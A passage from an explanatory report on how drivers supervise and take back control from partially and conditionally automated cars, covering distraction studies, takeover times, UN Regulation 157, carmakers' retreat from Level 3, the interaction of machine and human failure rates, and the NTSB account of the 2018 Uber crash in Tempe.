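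Group C had far more hours, and its drivers were busy with other things from the start. In the first fortnight, their odds of doing such a task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the second fortnight the ratio was 1.34, with an interval that includes no difference (0.69 to 2.59). The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have let these drivers adapt sooner. But group C also had newer software and a different introduction to the car, and the trial cannot separate these influences. The trial is stronger evidence that people do more other things at Level 2 than it is of how soon they start.

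Tesla drivers' behaviour also changed over a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a 2020 Model 3 for more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot. It examined the seconds before, during and after each of the car's reminders to hold the wheel. Around the mildest reminders, which made up 98% of the total, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time they spent looking off the road rose by nine points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving. The drivers had learned how long they could do these things before the car responded. But the car had already detected a problem at these moments, so the results are little guide to the rest of the trip, and the video was too poor to code glances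 for about a third of the reminders.

### Drift and deliberate misuse

A driver whose glances away from the road grow longer over a month may never notice the change, but other drivers knowingly break the rule about paying attention. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of Tesla users, describes one who takes 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email on familiar roads and another who reports travelling 44 miles without looking up. The first driver had also read an entire newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so Autopilot did not create the habit, though it may have made it easier. Some owners go further and defeat the sensors, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel so the car registers a hand.

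A few drivers may account for much of the worst behaviour. On 16 occasions in Mueller and colleagues' sample of 14 drivers, the warnings continued until the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Twelve of these involved one driver, and ten drivers had none. Even these drivers may not have been defying the warnings, because the sensors registered only a turning force on the wheel. In eight of the nine cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel when the warnings began.

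Drift can also turn into misuse through a series of small decisions. A driver who answers short messages without incident may move on to longer ones and end up knowingly doing what the manual forbids. Better information might help a driver who misunderstands the system, but it is less likely to help one who understands it and has concluded from experience that the rule is too strict.

In the survey behind *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers said that they monitored the car most of the time, and that sleeping, watching videos and texting were among the things they did least. They also reported doing some other tasks more with the automation on. People tend to under-report what they should not be doing, and drivers cannot report lapses they never noticed. Still, the survey is useful alongside interviews and videos in which the most striking cases get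 the most attention.

### Sleeping drivers on video

NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, cited the count in a September letter to the US transportation secretary. Some of the people may have been pretending or looking down, but it would be surprising if all of them were, so the videos are good evidence that drivers sometimes sleep while a Tesla keeps driving.

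The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep. A sleeping driver is counted only if somebody films and posts it and a journalist then finds the video, so the true number could be many times higher. Nobody knows how many hours of driving to divide that number by, either. The US regulator's current investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, covers 3.2 million cars. The 17 videos from this year could reflect more sleeping, more cars, or more people who think a sleeping Tesla driver is worth filming.

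The videos do not support a comparison with other cars either. Someone who falls asleep in a conventional car usually leaves the lane within seconds, so there is little chance to film them. It is also often unclear which system was running. Carscoops could not tell whether the driver in one recent video was using Full Self-Driving or only Autopilot. Calculating a usable rate would require cameras in a sample of cars selected regardless of how their owners behave, and a record of every hour driven.

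### Evidence that drivers stay alert

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations", meaning ones that posed some challenge. They then judged whether the driver had dealt with each in time. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the situation developed in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were "other", and the researchers found no slow or missed responses. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

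This result is compatible with the glance studies, because a driver may look away more on an empty stretch and still look up before a difficult merge. Functional vigilance concerns whether people respond when they need to, which matters more for safety than where they look from moment to moment.

But the method could miss the failures that matter most. Each case began with a disengagement, and a driver who fails to notice a hazard has no reason to take over. If the car got through safely anyway, the data would not show the lapse. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objects more generally that the research relied too heavily on machine learning and avoided the difficult questions of human factors.

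The number of miles is also small for judging rare events. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500) on Autopilot. When something does not happen in *n* independent trials, a standard rule puts the upper 95% limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. If each mile counts as a trial, even a perfect record is compatible with one missed response every 37,500 miles. At that rate, any one owner would rarely miss a response, but there would be many misses across millions of cars. The true uncertainty is greater because the miles came from a limited set of drivers with different habits.

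### Names and advertising

Some drivers may look away because they misunderstand what they have bought. A pilot supervises an aircraft's autopilot, but a car buyer may take the word to mean that the car drives itself. Newsday reports that car experts and regulators called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and that Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to it. The company says both of its systems require a fully attentive driver. Mueller and colleagues, who cite two earlier studies of product names, think names and advertisements may lead some drivers to expect the car to drive itself.

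The effect of a system's name on how people drive is hard to measure, because Tesla's systems also differ from other makers' in what they can do and how they monitor the driver, and their buyers may differ too. Drivers also became distracted when using Volvo's modestly named Pilot Assist, so a grand name is not necessary for distraction to occur.

The Volvo trial came close to testing the effect of sales talk. Groups A and B heard an introduction that stressed the system's limits. Group C's introduction stressed its benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before the driver tried it. Group C was the group that spent almost a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the first fortnight. Its different software and heavier motorway use could also explain this, so the result is only weak evidence that the introduction mattered. An experiment that varied only the introduction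 would be easy to run.

Safety claims in advertising can also shape what people expect. In a June 2026 letter to the US regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting Full Self-Driving with misleading statistics and warned that such claims may affect how drivers use it. Tesla has told consumers that the system is far safer than human driving, while also telling them to supervise it at all times. A driver who believes the safety claim has less reason to supervise the system, even one who knows exactly what "supervised" means.

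## Taking back control from the car

To resume driving, a driver who has been reading a phone has to notice that something is needed, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. Any of these steps can go wrong. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) points out that a signal may catch the driver's attention but leave too little time to work out what is happening, and that a quick turn of the wheel may be badly coordinated.

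### How long each stage takes

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. For most of them, the simulated car drove itself along a German motorway at 120 km/h, and some read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until a takeover request appeared. The researchers reported how long it took for 90% of the highly distracted drivers to complete each step of taking over, which is more useful than an average because slow drivers also need enough time to take control.

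Steadying the car takes longer than any of these steps. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a motorway simulator, either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away for ten seconds. In both cases drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to reach a stable position in the lane. They steered more steadily and kept their eyes on the road more consistently when the automation switched off at a predictable time.

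| Stage | What the researchers measured | Time after the request or switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and look | First glance at the road | 3–4 s |
| Get ready to act | Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Act | Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| Understand | First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |
| Steady the car | Stable position in the lane | 35–40 s |

The last row comes from Merat and colleagues and the others from Kuehn and colleagues. The table has no row for deciding, because a camera cannot record a decision. The steps are also not in the order a driving instructor would recommend, since many drivers seem to have switched off the automation several seconds before they checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, but a driver who has not looked cannot know whether the next lane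 is free.

Average takeover times are much shorter than these. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

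Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what slows drivers down. Holding a device delayed them by 1.33 seconds on average. Looking at a screen without holding it delayed them by only 0.29 seconds, so putting the device down and moving the arms back to the wheel probably accounts for much of the delay. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

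Drivers were also one second faster on their second takeover. Most of the 129 studies tested each person in several conditions, so an owner who has not seen a takeover request for months would probably be slower than the pooled average. Studies also tended to leave out people who never responded, which lowers the average further.

Nearly all of these experiments used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a book would take over.

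The slowest drivers matter most for safety. Eureka magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages therefore cannot show how much warning would be safe.

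### Why a fast reaction can be a poor one

Drivers react faster when they have less time to take over, but they often drive worse. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *“Take over!”* (2013), put BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing an accident blocking the lane, just as the car issued a takeover request. Drivers had either five or seven seconds before they would hit the wreck.

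Drivers with five seconds to take back control began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, about a second sooner than those with seven. They also braked more often when they could have steered round the accident, and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks. Three of the 15 stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Fewer than half the drivers in each group looked over their shoulder before changing lane. If a car had been in the blind spot, some of the fastest reactions could have caused a collision.

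Gold and colleagues also measured how close drivers came to losing grip. A tyre has a limited amount of grip to divide between braking and turning, so the demand on it depends on both at once:

*a* = √(*a*₁² + *a*₂²)

Here *a*₁ is the acceleration or braking along the road and *a*₂ is the acceleration sideways. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s² reaches a combined acceleration of about 7.1 m/s², close to the limit on many wet roads. With five seconds' warning, drivers resuming control reached an average peak of 6.81 m/s², compared with 2.89 for people who had been driving manually throughout. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.67 and 1.78. The groups were small, and the difference between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was significant, so two extra seconds of warning did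 not make up for not having been driving.

A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time lengthened their takeovers by 1.35 seconds on average, presumably because they used it to check mirrors and settle into position. The researchers concluded that engineers should try to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and need not aim for the quickest possible response.

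Liang and colleagues divide the warning time into the time the driver needs to take over and a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warning times left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer warning helps only up to a point, because if the request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right length also depends on speed. In one of the studies in the review, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

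Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need to take back control and time the warning to match. But drowsy or absorbed drivers, who need the most time, may also be the hardest to predict. The warning would have to come early enough to allow for errors in the car's prediction as well as the driver's slowness.

### When no request comes

A driver who receives a takeover request learns that there is a problem and that the car will not deal with it. When the car fails silently, the driver has to work out both. Researchers at Volvo Cars showed in 2018 that even drivers who have already seen the hazard can fail to realise that the car will not deal with it.

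They recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving and put them in a car that followed another at about 70 km/h around a rural test track. The car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved to avoid a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The object had been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it.

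The researchers ran three experiments, each with more precautions than the last.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short general briefing | None | Six steered away; the car braked for everyone |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual on the car's limits | To watch the road | Five hit the object |
| 3, half the drivers | 30 | Lesson with videos of the car's limits | To watch the road | Seven hit the object |
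| 3, other half | 30 | The same lesson | To watch the road and hold the wheel | Nine hit the object |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely solved this problem. In the later experiments nobody fell asleep, and drivers were looking at the road 93% of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared, up from 76%. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves (28%) hit it. Holding the wheel did not help, since seven of the nine people who crashed in the hands-on group were holding it.

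The researchers' explanation was that drivers saw the object but expected the car to brake or steer round it, and had run out of room by the time they realised it would not. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had understood too late that they needed to act. In the second and third experiments, people who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a scale from one to seven, and those who avoided the object rated it at 3.8. The lesson had covered objects that the car could not detect, but half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed it.

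Experiencing one failure did not reliably correct drivers' expectations either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers ran into the bag.

Some drivers were still inattentive. In the third experiment, about 38% of the people who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. Expectation is a more convincing explanation for the second experiment, in which all five people who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout those seconds.

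The 28% is not an estimate of what would happen on a public road, because the drivers knew they were in a study, researchers sat in the car with them, and some thought hitting the object would do no harm. Nobody drove the same course by hand, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation. They do show that a camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver intends to act. The researchers concluded that a car should either manage without the driver or keep the driver actively sharing control all the time.

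*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared this kind of failure with a takeover request, also on a test track. When no warning came, a third of drivers reacted late or not at all and crashed. When the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view, every driver resumed control and none crashed, whether the automated drive had been short or long (up to about 15 minutes). They also drove much as they did after a period of manual driving. The silent-failure test used the same scenario as Volvo's and may include some of the same drives, so it adds little independent confirmation. The takeover-request test adds more, because it suggests that ordinary drivers can cope with a handover if the request comes early enough. However, the automation also differed between the two tests, so the warning may not explain the whole difference in crashes.

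### What a Level 3 car must do

Level 3 depends on the car issuing that request. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the main international rules, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which cover systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver watching. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Drivers can use these systems only where national traffic law allows it. S&P Global lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few countries that do.

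The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. For something unexpected, such as roadworks, the request must come when the car detects it. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. UNECE explains that any built-in screen the driver is using for other things must also switch off. The driver may still be holding a phone or a book, however, and handheld devices cause the longest delays.

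The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If the driver has not done so after at least ten seconds, the car turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The regulation calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre, and a severe fault can trigger it at once. Based on figures from Kuehn and colleagues, ten seconds is long enough for most distracted drivers to switch off the automation, but some of them will not have checked the mirror and speedometer by then.

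The distances grow quickly with speed. A car travels 16.7 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36.1 at 130 km/h. The distances in the table are for a car that holds its speed during the ten-second wait and then brakes at 4 m/s², so the braking distance in metres is the square of the speed in metres per second divided by eight.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over after 8 seconds | 133 m | 289 m |
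| Driver does not respond for 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Car then brakes to a stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance if nobody takes over | 201 m | 524 m |

A car can use a map to anticipate a motorway exit half a kilometre away, but its sensors may not detect a broken-down lorry at that distance. Pipkorn notes that the draft regulation assumed systems could detect an event and notify the driver more than ten seconds ahead. When there is less warning than that, the car has to brake or avoid the hazard without help. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to handle the most dangerous few seconds without its driver, and then stop safely if the driver never responds. Stopping in a live motorway lane is itself risky.

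### Why companies gave up on handovers

In 2012 Google lent some of its employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road at all times. Cameras in the cars recorded one employee searching the back seat for a laptop at 65 mph. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or used their phones, and that one had fallen asleep. He said people found it hard to take over once they had lost track of their surroundings. Google therefore dropped the motorway system and set out to build cars that would never need a passenger to drive.

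The employees were supposed to supervise throughout, as a Level 2 driver must. Their behaviour is good evidence against relying on constant attention, but weaker evidence against Level 3, where the driver may look away and gets a warning. The same loss of awareness would still make any sudden handover difficult.

The carmakers that recently withdrew from Level 3 gave commercial reasons. Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class. In the United States, the system cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph. A Mercedes spokesperson said the company did not want to offer something without much benefit to customers, and expected a better system in two or three years (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Mercedes had also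 ended its contract with Luminar, which made the system's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Jacobs says this limited any expansion of the programme (*Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*).

BMW followed within weeks. Its €6,000 Personal Pilot L3, introduced in 2024, let drivers read email on the motorway, but only at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. The electrive article *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW planned to drop it from the 7 Series in the April 2026 update and replace it with a Level 2 system that works hands-free at up to 130 km/h. That system costs €1,450 in the iX3, and BMW can sell it in 60 countries. According to S&P Global, BMW's head of research and development said in March that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable. Stellantis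 had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 for similar reasons.

Buyers can choose a cheaper system that works at normal motorway speed over a more expensive one that works mainly in queues. Demand and cost are the most direct explanation for the withdrawals, and the manufacturer's liability at Level 3 is a further reason. Regulation explains less than carmakers' critics and defenders sometimes suggest. The slow spread of national laws kept the market small, but the UN limit had been 130 km/h for three years when BMW gave up on a system that worked only up to 60 km/h.

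Human factors still contributed by making Level 3 more expensive. If drivers could reliably take over within a second, the car would not need to detect hazards nearly as far ahead and would rarely have to handle them without the driver. Because they cannot, the manufacturer has to pay for extra sensors, a system that can bring the car to a stop, and testing to show that all of it works. The owner gets a car that does nearly all the driving, but only on a few roads and with somebody awake in the driver's seat. None of the companies cited crashes during takeovers as a reason for withdrawing, so this is an inference from what the systems have to do.

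The retreat to Level 2 also makes drivers supervise the car again, which they do badly. A BMW driver who could read email in a traffic jam must now watch the road the whole time, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Level 2 is cheaper partly because the driver supervises the car, and the manufacturer does not have to prove that it can drive safely for ten seconds until the driver takes over.

American manufacturers still plan to introduce Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off motorway driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In January 2026 Ford said it would also launch an eyes-off system in 2028, on its new, cheaper electric vehicle platform. S&P Global reports that both companies are meanwhile extending hands-free Level 2 to more models. It expects Level 3 to grow much more slowly than these systems until 2030, but thinks cheaper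 sensors and better computing could make later versions more viable.

By then, GM and Ford may be competing with cars that need no handover. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared way to test cars against them. A manufacturer that can meet those rules at an acceptable cost would have less reason to build a car that depends on its driver's response.

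## How machine failures and human lapses combine

When a person supervises a car, a mistake by the automation usually leads to a crash only if the person also fails to correct it. Better automation makes mistakes rarer, but it may also make the person worse at catching them. Car and driver together become safer only if the first effect is larger than the second.

### Multiplying two failure rates

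Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and a co-author turned this into a formula. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, were writing about prototypes that carry a paid "safety driver" while their makers work towards removing the driver altogether. They add that a similar approach could apply to partly automated cars on sale. In symbols, their idea is:

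*u* = *f* × *m*(*f*)

Here *f* is how often the automation fails per mile, *m* is the share of those failures that the person does not correct, whether by reacting late, wrongly or not at all, and *u* is the rate of uncaught failures. The notation *m*(*f*) means that the share depends on how often the automation fails. If it did not, halving the failures would halve the uncaught ones.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

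| Car | Automation fails | Person misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once per 1,000 miles | 1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| B | Once per 10,000 miles | 20% | One per 50,000 miles |
| C | Once per million miles | 50% | One per 2 million miles |

Car B's automation fails a tenth as often as car A's, but its driver misses 20 times as large a share of the failures, so twice as many go uncaught. Car C is still far safer, even though its driver misses half of all failures, because its automation rarely fails.

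In general, an improvement helps only if misses rise by a smaller factor than failures fall:

*m*₂ / *m*₁ < *f*₁ / *f*₂

Car B's automation fails a tenth as often as car A's, so B is safer only if its driver misses less than 10% of the failures. Once the automation fails less than once per 100,000 miles, the car is safer than car A even if its driver misses every failure. But because car A's driver catches 99% of failures, the automation can become up to a hundred times more reliable without any gain in safety if the driver misses a larger share of failures as they become rarer.

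### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk call the dangerous middle range the "valley of degraded supervision". They exclude cars that start to run off the road every few seconds, because they assume nobody would test one in public, and describe four later stages of maturity.

A car that fails moderately often keeps its supervisor alert, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are that the supervisor responds badly or eventually tires. In the valley, failures are infrequent enough that the supervisor may lose focus, but still too frequent for the car to be safe without help. If failures become very infrequent and the car detects most of them itself, it can warn a fairly disengaged driver early enough to take over, which is roughly what Level 3 promises. In the last stage, the car is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is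 there in case that belief is wrong.

A company should therefore supervise its safety drivers more strictly as its cars go from immature to moderately good, even though the natural temptation is to relax.

Owners of Level 2 cars may face the same problem. Carscoops reports that Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, crashed his Tesla while using Full Self-Driving. He now argues that such systems train drivers to trust them, and that the drivers are then blamed when something goes wrong.

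Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the hypothetical example of a car that should stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The example is convincing about what drivers come to expect, but it does not show that the better car is more dangerous. Even if its driver never intervenes, the better car runs only one sign in a thousand. The worse car runs 500 in a thousand unless its driver intervenes, so that driver would have to catch more than 499 out of every 500 failures to do better.

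### What is known about the curve

Koopman and Osyk drew their valley with hypothetical data. Laboratory studies support the idea that people miss more failures when a machine is steadily reliable, but a valley appears only if the miss rate rises faster than failures fall, and the crucial unknown is how steeply it rises. If it rises more slowly, better automation still makes the person and machine together safer, though by less than its makers might hope.

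Experiments are badly suited to measuring this because they have to make failures common. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, the researchers simulated a silent failure in every automated drive, with the car on course to hit a motorcycle. They told participants that the system was still in development and that they would need to intervene when it behaved unsafely. This suited a study of how drivers intervene, but the results are weak evidence about a driver who has had no trouble for 20,000 miles.

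Road data would be more realistic but slow to collect. To observe ten uncaught failures, researchers would need about a million miles in car A, half a million in car B and 20 million in car C. The manufacturer would probably update the software before they finished, which would change the failure rate.

One alternative is to measure the driver's attention continuously instead of waiting for failures. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) starts from the same formula and proposes a system that combines sensor data from driver and vehicle to measure attention. But attention is only part of *m*. In Volvo's test-track experiments, people who were watching the road still hit the obstacle because they expected the car to avoid it. Skill matters too, and an article from Bangor University about safety drivers in Uber robotaxis warns that they may lose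 their skills if they only observe.

Another option is to measure the car and its supervisor together and ignore the curve. Brad Templeton argues in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that if the combination performs well enough, testing does not inherently put the public at risk. This is the right measure for deciding whether a particular car is safe to use today, and makers use it in their own comparisons, such as those in Tesla's *Article 39*. But a combined figure does not include how many errors the driver caught, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen when an update makes errors rarer.

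There is good evidence that supervision gets worse as automation improves, but only weak evidence on whether it ever gets worse fast enough to cancel the improvement. No one has proven that every system passes through the valley, but the risk is plausible, and a manufacturer should have to rule it out for its own car.

### Different failures and shared causes

The formula treats all failures alike, but some are much easier to catch than others. Koopman distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the driver understands, such as the system not being designed to detect traffic lights. A misbehaviour is something like a sudden swerve, which may happen too fast for even a professional driver to correct. He considers such misbehaviours design defects and thinks nobody should blame the driver for them.

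A change in the mix of failures can also make a driver look complacent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car drifts slowly out of its lane nine times in 10,000 miles and swerves suddenly once. The driver misses 1% of the drifts and 50% of the swerves, or 5.9% of all failures. Engineers then eliminate the drifts. The driver is as attentive as before but now misses 50% of all failures. The number of missed failures has fallen slightly, from 0.59 to 0.50 per 10,000 miles.

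*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes a related point about automatic safety subsystems. As developers update an automated car, the chance that a subsystem can deal with a given failure may change. The same should apply to a human backup. A better calculation adds up the kinds of failure separately and weights each by the harm it does (*s*):

harm per mile = *f*₁*m*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*m*₂*s*₂ + …

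Another mistake is to estimate the two rates separately and assume that they are independent. Darkness, glare and fog can impair a camera and a person at once. A hypothetical car does half its miles at night. Its automation fails once per 100,000 miles by day and nine times by night, an average of five. Its driver misses 10% of failures by day and 50% by night, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 1.5 uncaught failures per 100,000 miles. The true figure is 2.3, because most of the failures happen at night, when the driver is also more likely to miss them.

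The emergency braking in Ford's hands-free system and the driver may both fail to respond to a stopped car on a dark motorway. A person adds the most protection where the automation fails in situations that people handle well.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's paid operator, was in the driver's seat. The account below draws mainly on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

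The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, and the NTSB considered it to be intended as a Level 4 system. But while it was under development, an operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much as the driver of a Level 2 car does. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

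The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 45 mph, the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
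| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Label returns to bicycle, now in the car's path; software holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over steering | Turns the wheel |

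The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had tracked her throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

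Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The system therefore relied on the operator in the most urgent cases, and in this case the alert came only a fifth of a second before impact.

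Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

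#### What the operator was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because it was about to stop driving itself, and she took control three seconds later. But it gave her no useful warning of the failure that killed Herzberg.

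The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That seems right, but it isn't certain. Drivers in Volvo's track experiments had about as long, and some still hit the obstacle even though their eyes were on the road. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and waiting for that would have used up some of the time.

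The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The video shows where she was looking well before the crash, so the diagnosis is not inferred from the crash itself. But she put the phone in place before setting off, so she was deliberately breaking the rules and not just losing attention. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Recordings of those trips might have shown whether the habit grew, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed any recordings of her.

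#### What the company was doing

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that Uber's change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road.

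Uber had cameras facing its operators but checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company should have known by then that operators were not reliably watching the road. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing.

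The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

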